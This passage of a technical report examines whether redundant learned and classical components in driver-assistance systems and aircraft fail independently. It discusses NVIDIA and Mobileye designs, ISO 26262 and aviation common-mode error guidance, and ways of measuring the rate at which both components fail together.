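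In January 2026, NVIDIA said it expected the system to be on US roads by the end of the year. It is a level 2 system, so the car steers and brakes but the driver has to supervise it. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pair of stacks for a new S-Class intended for future driverless taxis. Those taxis would have no driver to correct the car if both stacks failed together, so it would matter much more that the stacks fail differently.

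### What each stack does and what they share

Conventional driving software finds objects, predicts their movements and plans a path in separate modules. NVIDIA's safety report describes end-to-end driving as a single model that turns sensor data into the car's path. NVIDIA says the guardrails for this model are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, collision warning and blind-spot monitoring. They also include "world model perception", software that builds a picture of the car's surroundings.

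Some of that software is probably learned rather than written by hand. NVIDIA's safety report says that perception in its driving platform combines traditional signal processing with deep learning, and that the platform runs more than 20 neural networks at once. This describes the platform in general, not the CLA specifically. *Navigating San Francisco*, an article that appears to be a machine-written summary of NVIDIA's demonstration video, says that the classical stack's perception, mapping and prediction modules also learn from data. If so, the "classical" stack mixes learned and classical components, and both stacks may rely on neural networks to detect pedestrians.

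The same article lists 10 cameras, 5 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a single computer. The car has no lidar and no detailed prebuilt map. It works out the lanes as it drives and uses an ordinary navigation map for the route. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) also reports that the demonstration car used only cameras and radar.

In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Radar can back up a camera, but if both driving stacks use the same cameras, dirt on a lens affects both. NVIDIA addresses one kind of shared failure on the computer with a hypervisor, a software layer that isolates the safety-critical functions so that a crash elsewhere cannot affect the vehicle's controls.

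### Choosing between two paths

According to *Navigating San Francisco*, both stacks propose a path, and a final module chooses the one that best meets safety and comfort constraints. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts. This evaluator is probably the module that chooses the path.

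The module needs a picture of the surroundings to judge whether a path is safe, and the article does not specify where that picture comes from. Suppose it comes from the classical stack, which has missed a pedestrian. The learned stack plans a path around her, while the classical stack plans to drive straight on. Because the pedestrian is missing from the module's picture, it rejects the swerve as unnecessary and chooses the straight path, and the car hits her even though the learned stack had detected her.

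The pair therefore has two ways to fail. If q is the probability that the module chooses the unsafe path when only one path is unsafe, then

P(car takes an unsafe path) = P(both unsafe) + q × P(exactly one unsafe).

Suppose each stack proposes an unsafe path on one demand in a thousand, and the two fail independently. Both are then unsafe on one demand in a million, and exactly one is unsafe on about 2,000 in a million. If the module that chooses between the two paths picks the unsafe one in 5% of those 2,000 cases, the car takes an unsafe path on about 101 demands in a million, and both stacks are unsafe on only one of them. Evidence that the stacks fail differently is therefore of little use without evidence of how often the module chooses wrongly.

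### The public evidence for dissimilarity

When NVIDIA launched its Halos safety system in March 2025, it described a "diverse AV stack" that combines modular components with end-to-end models. On its product page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". "Diverse" is only a claim about design. "Independent" could mean just that the checks are separate programs, or that their failures are statistically independent. The product page gives no measurement to support the second meaning.

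Kani lists several outside assessments that provide evidence about the car's safety, but none of them measures how often the two stacks fail together. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process and found that its operating system conforms to the strictest level of the car industry's main safety standard. Another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA also earned Euro NCAP's best overall score of 2025. Turing Post points out that NVIDIA publicly uses the name "Halos" for its whole range of safety products and processes, whereas Kani, in an interview, also used it for the classical guardrails alone. A certificate for a part of Halos may therefore have nothing to do with the guardrails.

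NVIDIA has also published its method for gathering safety evidence. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives four example requirements, including at most one false emergency braking event at high speed in 10,000 hours and at most one serious conflict at an intersection in 20,000 hours. None of them limits joint failures of the two stacks.

The framework could measure them, though. Its standard interfaces connect the simulator, the driving software and the scoring program, so engineers can replace any one without changing the others. They could run each stack alone through the same scenes and publish how often both succeed, only one does, or neither does.

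### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, another supplier of driving systems, uses one subsystem that relies only on cameras and another that relies only on radar and lidar. Each subsystem has to detect everything and build a complete picture of the surroundings by itself. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the common practice of combining all sensor data before building one picture. The company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone.

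Mobileye's safety argument is that separating the sensors increases the "independence" (its quotation marks) of the subsystems, in the sense that the chance of overlooking a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' separate chances. It measures perception by the mean time between failures and counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. Showing that a car with combined sensor data is safe enough would take hundreds of millions of hours of recorded driving, and as much again for every software update. Mobileye argues that with separate subsystems, tens of thousands of hours are enough to validate each one.

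Two mean times in hours do not multiply to give a third, because the result would be in square hours. The calculation also needs the number of critical objects per hour, d. A subsystem with mean time T_A misses one critical object in T_A × d, and the other misses one in T_B × d. If the misses are independent, the mean time between joint misses is

T_pair = T_A × T_B × d.

With 10,000 hours for each subsystem, this gives 100 million hours if there is one critical object an hour, in line with Mobileye's figures, but only a million if there is one every hundred hours.

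Without assuming independence, the formula is

T_pair = T_A / P(B misses, given that A has missed).

If the cameras miss one object in 10,000 hours, and the pair may miss only one in 100 million hours, the radar and lidar subsystem may miss no more than one in 10,000 of the objects that the cameras miss. If it misses one in a hundred, the pair fails once in a million hours. By the 3/n bound, confirming the one-in-10,000 rate directly takes about 30,000 camera misses without a joint miss, which would take 300 million hours to collect. The shorter validation is sufficient only if engineers can establish in some other way that the two subsystems fail independently.

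Mobileye has a better physical reason to expect dissimilar failures than NVIDIA, whose two stacks use the same cameras. Lidar works when it is too dark for a camera, and radar works in fog too thick for either. But heavy spray behind a truck may trouble cameras and lidar at once, and a low plastic object may reflect little radar. The product of the two miss probabilities has to be accurate in these cases too, because misses are likely in them.

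Dividing the system by sensor also does not separate learned components from classical ones. Both subsystems may contain neural networks, and if they share labelling instructions that leave out a type of object, both may learn to ignore it. The closest thing to a learned and classical pair may be within the camera subsystem, where Mobileye detects vehicles both by pattern recognition in a single image and by triangulation between several cameras. Triangulation uses geometry, but it first has to match points between images, so a plain white trailer against a bright sky could make both methods fail.

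The multiplication applies only to missed objects. The rates of false alarms add instead. If each subsystem brakes the car without cause once in 10,000 hours, the car does so about once every 5,000 hours. The multiplication also leaves out decisions about how to drive, for which Mobileye relies on formal rules for keeping safe distances, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

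ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, handles redundancy without multiplying probabilities. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level determines how rigorous the development has to be, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018). Requirements rated below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", and need no special safety measures.

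ISO 26262 lets a developer split a requirement between two redundant elements and then develop one or both at a lower level. For example, two elements at level B can together meet a level D requirement, or one element can be at D and the other at QM. The second split suits a network with a guardrail, with the guardrail at D and the network at QM, because the standard's methods are a poor fit for networks. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of its recommended methods still apply when people cannot interpret a component's inner workings. Even with a full specification, which nobody has for recognizing pedestrians, only about a quarter of the verification methods apply, although nearly all of the testing methods do.

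Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe a design in which the learned component counts as not safety-related and a monitor has to meet the safety level that the learned component would otherwise have had. But if the monitor needs a neural network to detect obstacles, the level D monitor itself contains a learned component, which is the problem the design was meant to avoid. Emergency braking that could act on radar alone, with hand-written signal processing, would not have this problem.

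Any such split requires "sufficient independence" between the elements, which the developer must show by dependent failure analysis, a search for common causes and cascading failures. A common cause, such as a power cut, makes both elements fail. In a cascading failure, a fault in one element makes the other fail, for instance by using up the computer's memory. The elements are sufficiently independent if the developer finds no plausible cause that would violate the original requirement, or controls every such cause with suitable measures. NVIDIA applies this analysis repeatedly during development, according to its safety report.

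The following table illustrates what such an analysis might cover for a car with two stacks. It does not come from NVIDIA.

| Shared element | How it could defeat both stacks | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lenses | Dirt hides the same pedestrian from both | Detect dirt, brake on radar |
| Computer | A fault delays both | Isolate programs, alert the driver |
| Camera alignment | Both see an obstacle in the wrong place | Compare positions with radar |
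| Labelling instructions | Both learn to ignore the same objects | Write separate instructions |
| Low contrast at dusk | Both miss the same dark object | Measure joint misses |

In the last two rows, no component has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough. An analysis that traces only power supplies, memory and wiring could find two stacks sufficiently independent even though the same scenes are hard for both. A finding of sufficient independence is also a judgement about causes and does not quantify joint failures, so it does not justify multiplying the stacks' failure rates.

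Morikawa and Matsubara try to bridge this gap by treating a network's wrong answer as a component failure. They suggest that three or more redundant networks could benefit from a rule in ISO 26262 that requires no further measures against three simultaneous independent hardware faults. The freight-train designers borrowed a similar rule from a railway standard. Both rules cover only independent faults, so designers must establish independence before relying on them. Morikawa and Matsubara would seek it by using different kinds of input, or different models, training data and teams.

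### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two car standards to components that use AI. It calls for safety requirements on the data as well as the software, an analysis of how gaps in the data or training lead to wrong outputs, and monitoring once the cars are in use. This gives an assessor of a pair of stacks a reason to check whether both learned from the same recordings and labels, which an analysis of hardware faults might never cover. According to Topan and colleagues, TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's level 4 system against ISO/PAS 8800 and the two older standards. The assessment covered the safety management planning and the testing strategy, not measured results.

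UL 4600, the standard under which the freight-train designers hoped to certify their detectors, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would suit the S-Class taxi better than the CLA. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, that addresses the topics and pitfalls listed in the standard. The standard also requires measurements in operation that can show when a claim is no longer true. A developer who claims that two stacks seldom miss the same obstacle would therefore need a way to detect joint misses on the road. Neither standard sets how much dependence between the stacks is acceptable, so that is left to the developer's argument and the assessor's judgement.

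### Logs of disagreement

Since both stacks run all the time, the car can record every disagreement between them. This requires no labels, so it is practical for a whole fleet. Engineers can review the recordings, decide which stack was right, and identify the weather or road types in which each one fails alone. After an update, a new pattern of disagreement is an early sign that retraining has changed when the network fails.

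Comparing the two systems' paths reveals many differences that do not matter, because there is often more than one safe way to drive. Mobileye notes that two people may disagree about whether to yield at a junction, but not about whether there is a car in front of them. Lists of detected obstacles are easier to compare, but an end-to-end network may not produce such a list. Engineers then have to infer from the network's path whether it detected a pedestrian, which they can do only if the pedestrian was in its way.

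It is also better to define a miss as a detection that comes too late to avoid the obstacle. A log that compares individual video frames would fill up with cases in which one stack was only a few frames behind. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when a car at first overlooks a hazard. In its example for fast driving between junctions, the car either detects the hazard late or crashes after 0.8 seconds on average.

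The disagreement log cannot contain an obstacle that both stacks missed, because they agreed that nothing was there. If pA and pB are the two stacks' failure rates and J is the rate at which both fail together, they disagree at a rate of pA + pB − 2J. Two stacks that disagree on 1% of obstacles could each fail on 0.5% and never together, or each fail on 5.5% and together on 5%.

### Estimating what both systems missed

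Engineers can estimate the total number of obstacles, including those that every detector missed, with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For obstacles, the set that each detector finds is treated as one catch.

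Suppose that both A and B detected 10,000 obstacles, A alone detected another 100, and B alone another 50. A found 10,000 of the 10,050 that B found. If A is equally good at finding the obstacles that B missed, the ratio of found to missed must be the same there:

100 / (missed by both) = 10,000 / 50.

The number missed by both is then 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5, so the developer might report that about one obstacle in 20,000 is missed by both systems.

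But "equally good at finding the obstacles that B missed" means that the failures are independent, so the estimate relies on the independence it is supposed to test. The log would be the same however many obstacles both systems missed.

| Missed by both | A's miss rate | B's miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 1.03% | 9% |
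| 50 | 0.98% | 1.47% | 50% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 91% |

Scenes that are hard for both detectors make the estimate of missed obstacles too low, as wary fish that avoid both nets do to a biologist's population estimate. For example, 9,000 obstacles might appear in clear air, where both detectors find all of them, and 1,000 in fog, where each detector finds half, independently of the other. In fog, both find 250, each finds another 250 alone, and both miss 250. Combining the clear and foggy scenes gives 9,250 found by both and 250 by each alone, so the estimate is 250 × 250 / 9,250, or about 7, when the true number is 250.

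A separate estimate for fog gives the right answer here because the detectors fail independently within the fog. But no way of dividing the log would account for a kind of obstacle that neither detector ever finds, because such objects would add nothing to any of the three counts.

### A separate source of truth

Only something other than the two detectors, such as an extra sensor on a test car, can reveal joint misses. NVIDIA's reference vehicle for collecting data can carry lidar, which the CLA lacks, so its recordings could show obstacles that both cameras and radar missed. Suppose the lidar detects 90% of the 10,150 obstacles in the log, plus 18 that neither stack reported. If it also detects 90% of the obstacles that both stacks missed, there were about 20 joint misses, forty times the capture-recapture estimate.

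That calculation also assumes that the lidar fails independently of the two stacks. The assumption is more plausible for dark clothing at night than for fog, where the lidar has trouble too. Human labellers who look at the same camera images cannot mark a pedestrian whom the darkness hid from the camera. Later frames can help, since an obstacle that was invisible at 80 metres may be obvious at 20, and engineers can then check when each stack first reacted. On a test track, engineers know exactly which obstacles are present, but they test only the obstacles they chose to place there.

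Automatic labels need checking before use. Topan and colleagues warn that a systematic error in them can bias an entire safety claim. They propose measuring how often the labelling tool misses an object or reports one that isn't there, and accounting for these errors in the safety argument. If the labelling tool is a larger network related to the one in the car, it may miss the same objects, and these shared misses will look correct.

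### Searching for scenes that defeat both

The two systems rarely fail together in ordinary driving, so engineers can look for joint failures in simulation. Topan and colleagues describe how to vary a recorded drive by changing the car's speed, changing when another car crosses its path, or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. Their tools can also add rain, snow or wildfire smoke. *Navigating San Francisco* reports that NVIDIA replays more than a million reconstructed scenes a day.

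A search for joint failures needs a score that depends on both systems. Let gA be the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle when system A drives through a scene, and gB the same for B. The search should minimise the larger of the two gaps. If a scene gives gaps of 0.1 and 6 metres, A nearly crashes but B is in no danger. A scene with gaps of 1 and 1.2 metres is a better place to continue the search, although a search for A's failures alone would rank the first one higher. Engineers should also run any scene they find with the complete car, in case the final module chooses badly.

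The security study *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used optimisation to design object shapes that a system combining camera and lidar would fail to detect. The shapes worked in more than 90% of cases across several types of object, and the researchers 3D-printed some to confirm the effect with real sensors. In simulation, a car with industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The study shows that a single object can defeat both kinds of sensor, but such shapes are unlikely to turn up on a road by accident, so the 90% figure does not measure how often both sensors would fail together in traffic.

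A search that finds nothing proves much less. The 3/n bound applies to demands drawn at random from real operation, so it does not cover scenes that a search program selects. Topan and colleagues make the same point about recorded driving, where data with too many motorway miles cannot support a claim about city junctions. A million variations on 500 recorded drives may also contain little more variety than the 500 drives. Counting them as a million independent demands would put the joint failure rate below 3 in a million, when 500 independent demands would only put it below 0.6%. A search also cannot reveal a shared weakness to something that the simulator leaves out.

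Engineers can estimate the probability of joint failure from a simulation if they draw the scenes at random and know how much more often each kind appears in the simulation than on the road. If foggy scenes are a hundred times too common, each joint failure in fog counts as a hundredth of a failure. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the simulator and the assumed frequency of fog.

### Degrading what both systems receive

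Engineers can degrade the shared inputs in ordinary scenes instead of searching for unusual ones. They can blur or cover a camera, delay its images, give both stacks a wrong route, or turn a camera slightly out of alignment. An alignment error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, which is enough to make a pedestrian at the edge of the road appear to be on the pavement. If both stacks use the same alignment data, they make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

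In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added artificial snow, fog, blur and noise to test images, and the performance of standard detectors fell to as little as 30% to 60% of its original level. They scored each detector separately, so the result does not show how many objects several detectors missed together. For a pair, engineers have to count the objects both detectors miss at each level of image corruption, as in this invented example.

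| Added fog | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Light | 5% | 8% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Dense | 40% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

These two systems would have appeared independent if tested only in clear air. If 98% of obstacles occur in clear air, 1.5% in light fog and 0.5% in dense fog, both systems miss about 0.21% of all obstacles, roughly seven times the rate their overall miss rates would predict if they failed independently. Most of these joint misses occur in dense fog. If dense fog were half as common and clear air correspondingly more common, the joint rate would fall to about 0.12%, so the test is of limited use without weather records.

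The degradation also has to be realistic for every sensor at once. Adding snow to the camera images while leaving the lidar data clean would make Mobileye's two subsystems look more dissimilar than they are in a snowstorm.

A car may be able to avoid driving itself in the worst conditions by handing control to the driver. NVIDIA's safety report says the system should do this when, for example, heavy rain affects the sensors. If the car in the example always did this before the fog became dense, the joint misses while it was driving itself would fall from 0.21% of all obstacles to about 0.03%. Engineers should therefore record how dense the fog is at the handover and whether the driver still has time to react.

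## How aviation authorities judge whether two designs are different enough

Counting joint failures requires two finished components and many test cases with known answers. Aircraft manufacturers choose an architecture years before they have either, and an authority has to judge whether the redundant parts differ enough. In 2025 the aviation authorities of Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada agreed on a method for this judgement in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. Manufacturers had complained that the authorities applied different criteria, so an aircraft approved by one took a long time to be accepted by the others.

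A common mode error is a single mistake that affects several components the designers assumed to be independent, such as a wrong limit in a requirement that two programs implement. All four authorities already had a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Their guidance was less explicit about single mistakes, and people disagreed about whether careful development was enough or the aircraft also had to survive a mistake that went undetected.

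The method covers mistakes in requirements, design and implementation on large transport aeroplanes. It leaves manufacturing, installation and maintenance errors to other work, although concern about manufacturing errors is growing. The team mostly discussed fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and took no position on other kinds of aircraft. The method's examples involve conventional software and electronics, so applying it to a neural network would extend it beyond those examples.

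### Making errors rarer and tolerating them

A development error can remain in an approved design for years without any effect, until a particular combination of inputs, system state, weather or crew actions turns it into a failure. The developers probably did not foresee that combination, or they would have tested for it. The authorities therefore require both error minimization, which means developing the system carefully enough that few mistakes are left, and error tolerance, which means designing it so that any that are left do not cause a catastrophe.

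Neither review nor a backup system can replace the other. A manufacturer cannot make up for a missing backup by reviewing the primary system more thoroughly, because a backup protects against mistakes that the reviewers did not think of.

The authorities accept that tolerating every development error may be impractical, and they compare the problem with engine failures. If a rotor bursts, a fragment may hit another engine, and no aircraft layout rules this out entirely. Designers separate critical systems as far as they can and justify the risk that remains. Likewise, the authorities expect manufacturers to design systems that tolerate development errors "to the maximum practical extent", using current techniques. Because those techniques can improve, a design that passes today might not pass in ten years.

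### Different behaviour and different implementation

Two components have functional independence if their requirements specify different behaviour. They have item development independence if their developers implemented them differently, for instance by writing separate programs for different processors. Only functional independence protects against a mistake in the requirements.

According to the Certification Management Team, using different compilers protects against compiler errors, but not against errors in the source code or the requirements. Using different source code adds protection against coding errors, but not against errors in the requirements. Giving one team a requirement as text and the other the same requirement as a diagram does not protect against those errors either. Suppose a requirement allows the flaps to extend at up to 250 knots, when the safe limit is 200. Two teams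 write the program in different languages and use different compilers. Both programs extend the flaps at 230 knots, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

Even the protection against coding errors is only partial, since separate programmers in the launch interceptor experiment made some of the same mistakes.

The authorities admit that it is hard to say how different two behaviours must be. They consider it a favourable sign if the second function behaves differently or more simply, uses fewer sensors, or handles its signals in another way. Their preferred example of good practice is a simple backup. By these criteria, the lidar check in Perception Simplex complements a neural network better than the freight train's conventional channel does, because that channel has the same task as the network and also uses camera images. The ACAS Xu networks have no functional independence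 from the table, because the table is their requirement.

(The authorities mostly write "diversity" for such differences. They use "dissimilarity" only for differences in software and electronic hardware, a narrower meaning than failing on different inputs.)

### Looking for one mistake that defeats both

The assessment starts from a catastrophic event, such as losing the flaps without a warning to the crew. Engineers can work backwards from it using an error tree, which resembles a fault tree but contains no probabilities and has branches that end in possible mistakes instead of broken parts. The tree identifies combinations of errors that could cause the event. For each combination, engineers ask whether a single mistake could produce all the errors in it, and whether some feature of the design would contain the effect. If no feature would, they look for a practical addition to the design,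 then assess the changed design again.

The level of detail in an analysis affects which mistakes engineers can find. Engineers who treat a flight-control computer as one box cannot see whether the same mistake could disable both the normal mode and the switch to the backup mode. If they break it down into individual filters and limits, each piece looks simple enough to be free of errors, and they miss mistakes in how the pieces interact.

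The authorities illustrate the method with an imaginary flap system that has a command lane and a monitoring lane. They stress that the example's verdicts are illustrative, not policy.

- Both lanes send out the flap position through identical chips, so a mistake in the chip's design would corrupt both outputs in the same way. The example accepts this, because the data carry a checksum. The receiving computer would detect the corruption and use a safe default value.
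- One processor in the monitoring lane helps to release the flap brake and also watches for flaps that do not respond. A mistake in this processor could both stop the flaps and suppress the warning. The example rejects the design.
- A mistake in the requirements for the flap motor could coincide with one in the requirements for the cockpit warnings. The example accepts this, because different suppliers developed the two systems for different purposes.

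Identical parts can therefore be acceptable if something else limits the effects of their errors, but a nominally separate monitor can be useless if the error it should detect also disables it.

Whenever a manufacturer relies on a difference between two designs, the authorities want to know what differs, what is the same or similar, which sources of error the difference covers, and what exposure remains. They see no value in making designs different for its own sake.

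A manufacturer may justify the remaining exposure with a long service history, simplicity, extra testing or action by the crew, but none of these counts as tolerance. To claim simplicity, the manufacturer must use tests and analyses to ensure that the component behaves correctly in all foreseeable conditions, and a neural network that interprets images is far too complex for that. Crew action seldom helps, because pilots need a procedure to follow and nobody can write one for an unknown mistake.

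### A learned runway detector beside radio or satellite guidance

The following application of the method is this report's own, not the authorities'. A neural network finds the runway in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. Guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, includes a visual landing guidance system of this general kind among its use cases. A conventional system determines the same position using either an instrument landing system, which relies on radio beams from antennas beside the runway, or satellite positioning and stored runway coordinates. If the two results differ by more than a set amount, the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The main danger is that both results are wrong in the same way.

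| Error source | What differs | What the two share | Test that would expose a common error | Residual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | One interprets an image, the other measures a deviation from a path | Definition of the landing threshold, descent angle, limit for disagreement | Approaches to unusual runways, checked against a separate survey | Hazards that no requirement mentions, such as a vehicle on the runway |
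| Runway database | Radio beams do not depend on stored coordinates | Coordinates, if satellite guidance and the camera system both use them | Insert mistakes and see whether the results disagree | A wrong convention applied to every runway |
| Sensors | Light or radio waves | Attitude sensors and clock, if both use them | Give both a false pitch angle or a delayed time | Errors smaller than the limit for disagreement |
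| Training data and labels | Only the network learns from examples | Satellite positions and coordinates used to calculate labels | Label a sample by hand from a separate survey | Kinds of runway missing from both training and test data |
| Preprocessing | Image cropping or signal filtering | Satellite position, if it decides where the camera system looks | Shift that position and see whether the camera's result follows | Scenes where the shifted view contains another plausible runway |
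| Software tools | Training software for the network only | Compiler, operating system, mathematical library | Rebuild one program with other tools and compare results | Errors common to both sets of tools |
| Hardware | Camera or radio receiver | Power supply, data network, type of processor | Interrupt power and inject processor faults | Undiscovered design errors in a shared processor |
| Operating conditions | Fog blinds the camera but not the radio | Snow can hide markings and distort the radio glide path | Count joint errors on approaches in each kind of weather | Fog, when the camera cannot check the other system |

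The shared labels are easy to overlook because they do not appear in a diagram of the finished aircraft. Developers need to know where the runway is in thousands of training images, and they can calculate this from the aircraft's satellite position and the runway's stored coordinates instead of marking it by hand. At some airports, aircraft have to land beyond a threshold further along the pavement, often because of obstacles under the approach. If the database stores the end of the pavement instead, the network learns to treat that as the threshold, and the satellite guidance makes the same error because it uses the same coordinates.

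At a runway whose threshold lies 300 metres further along, both systems then place the descent path 300 metres too early. On a normal 3-degree descent, the aircraft is 300 × tan 3°, or about 16 metres, too low as it passes over the obstacles. The two results agree, so nothing warns the crew. Radio guidance would give a different path, because engineers position its antennas for the correct threshold.

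A typing mistake in one runway's coordinates, by contrast, shifts the satellite guidance, but a network trained on many correctly labelled runways still finds the threshold in the image, provided that the camera system does not use the stored coordinates in flight. The disagreement between the two results reveals the mistake. An assessor therefore has to trace how each kind of database mistake affects both results, rather than only recording that both systems use the runway database.

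Preprocessing can also make the camera system depend on the satellite position. To save computing time, the camera system might search only the part of the image where the satellite position indicates a runway. If that position is wrong by the distance between two parallel runways, the system may detect the wrong runway and so appear to confirm the incorrect position.

A pair that includes radio guidance has several of the signs of functional independence that the authorities use, including different sensors and signal handling. A second program that looked for the runway's edges in the same images would differ in little more than its implementation.

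The authorities also want manufacturers to examine the loss of a function as carefully as wrong outputs. In fog, the camera detects the runway too late or not at all. If the aircraft is allowed to land only when both systems agree, it cannot land when pilots most need guidance, but if it is allowed to continue on radio guidance alone, no second system checks that guidance.

### Judgement and measurement

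The Certification Management Team wants the assessment to state which errors a feature covers, but not to quantify that coverage. It gives little argument for this, but several reasons follow from the method. A development error is either in the design or not, and nobody knows which situation will trigger it, so it has no failure rate like that of a part that wears out. The assessment also takes place early, when there may be nothing to test. The authorities already accept in their guidance that exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible. For the rarest failures, no practical test could confirm the figure, as Butler and Finelli argued. A guessed probability might also do harm, since someone could multiply it by another and get a reassuringly small result.

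The disadvantage is that the result depends on who makes the judgement, so a manufacturer can follow every step and still get different answers from two authorities. The authorities call the assessment "inherently subjective" and concede that they cannot fully harmonise which results are acceptable without being too prescriptive.

Measurement has a strong case when one component is learned. Networks that interpret images usually fail often enough to count, and a developer can repeat the count after each retraining. Words such as "partly covered" also hide large differences. Suppose the camera has to catch errors in the radio guidance. It misses 0.1% of them in clear air and all of them in fog, and 2% of approaches take place in fog. If radio errors are equally likely in all weathers, the camera misses

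0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 2.1%

of them overall, and fog accounts for about 95% of those misses. Making the network ten times better in clear air would only reduce the total to 2.0%. The table identifies fog as a residual exposure, but only the figures show that it outweighs everything else. Engineers would not have to wait for real radio errors to obtain such figures, because they could add artificial ones to recorded approaches.

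Counting can also reveal joint failures that do not come from a common mode error, which is one mistake that affects several components. For example, snow could cause the camera to fail because the network has seen few white runways, and the radio guidance to fail because snow in front of the antenna distorts the beam. These weaknesses are unrelated, so an engineer who looked only for a shared mistake could correctly find none, even though both systems could fail on the same approach.

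The authorities' flap example shows how this could happen. They dismiss as unrealistic the idea that one mistake could cause both a software error and a processor error. They may well be right, but Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults often caused failures on the same input. Their programs all performed the same task, so the finding applies more to two systems that both guide an aircraft to a runway than to the flap system's separate functions.

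Counting joint failures can also miss errors. If the developers check both guidance systems against the same wrong threshold coordinates, they will record a joint success every time. Tracing error sources can expose this mistake without a test flight. For a learned component, it therefore makes sense to fill in the table first, use it to choose the test conditions and the source of the right answers, and then count joint failures. The count can support a claim about how much the second component helps, but the argument that catastrophic failures are as rare as aviation requires will still rest largely on judgement.

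### Aircraft architectures with a learned component

In aviation, each function has a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. Redundancy can lower the level that one of the components must meet, much as ISO 26262 allows for cars. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the usual arrangements still work when one component uses machine learning.

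In a conventional pair, a simple monitor might need level A while the complex function it monitors needs only level C. When one component backs up another, the primary usually gets level A and the backup level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that designers could reverse this for a learned primary and assign level A to the conventional backup. In the runway pair, the radio guidance would then need level A and the network level C. Like the levels for cars, these describe how rigorously a component is developed, not how often it fails.

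A learned component may be unable to meet even level C. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. A manufacturer can also claim the reduction only once. If it has lowered the level because the aircraft has two guidance systems, it cannot use a monitor in the camera system to justify lowering the level again.

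A level A monitor around a learned function would have to detect all the function's failures in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function could be allowed to disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolating the monitor from the function could meet the second requirement, but they doubt anyone can meet the first. Many monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs are also learned. A hand-written monitor can check whether an input lies within the approved operating conditions only if someone can define those conditions completely, which is hard for camera images. Some inputs also make the function fail even though they look ordinary.

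They see compelling evidence that monitors with a safe fallback work in aviation, and cite an automatic ground collision avoidance system as an example. But it is difficult to specify what the monitor should check when the function it monitors interprets images.

One possible improvement is a separate sensor that detects conditions in which the network is known to perform poorly. For the runway detector, an instrument that measures visibility could alert the aircraft when the camera can no longer check the radio guidance. But it could warn only of conditions that the developers already knew to be a problem, and it would not replace the missing check.

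Developers may, for convenience, give the monitor the same cropped and scaled images as the network. Fenn and colleagues point out that an error in the preprocessing software could then mislead both, so that software must meet the monitor's higher assurance level.

They regard the ACAS Xu hybrid as effectively a single channel because either the network or the table handles each input, but never both. The network therefore gets no reduction in its assurance level.

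Another technique enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object, by an amount calculated to ensure that the whole object lies inside. The technique has a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only objects that the network has detected, because a missed object has no box to enlarge. Fenn and colleagues therefore suggest combining the technique with other measures, such as a second channel with different sensors and a different detection method.

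### What EASA adds for learned components

EASA's concept paper (second issue, March 2024) sets out what the agency expects from machine learning that assists people or works with them. Its four parts cover trustworthiness analysis (including a safety assessment), assurance of the learning process, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. In the authorities' terms, learning assurance mostly makes errors rarer, while tolerance of errors, through a monitor or a conventional backup for example, fits most naturally under risk mitigation. A developer who documented the training data perfectly would still have to consider what happens when the network is wrong.

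The concept paper is not binding, but EASA may use it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. According to the paper, aviation's high safety requirements are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. Combinations of these methods with machine learning are classed in the paper as "hybrid AI".

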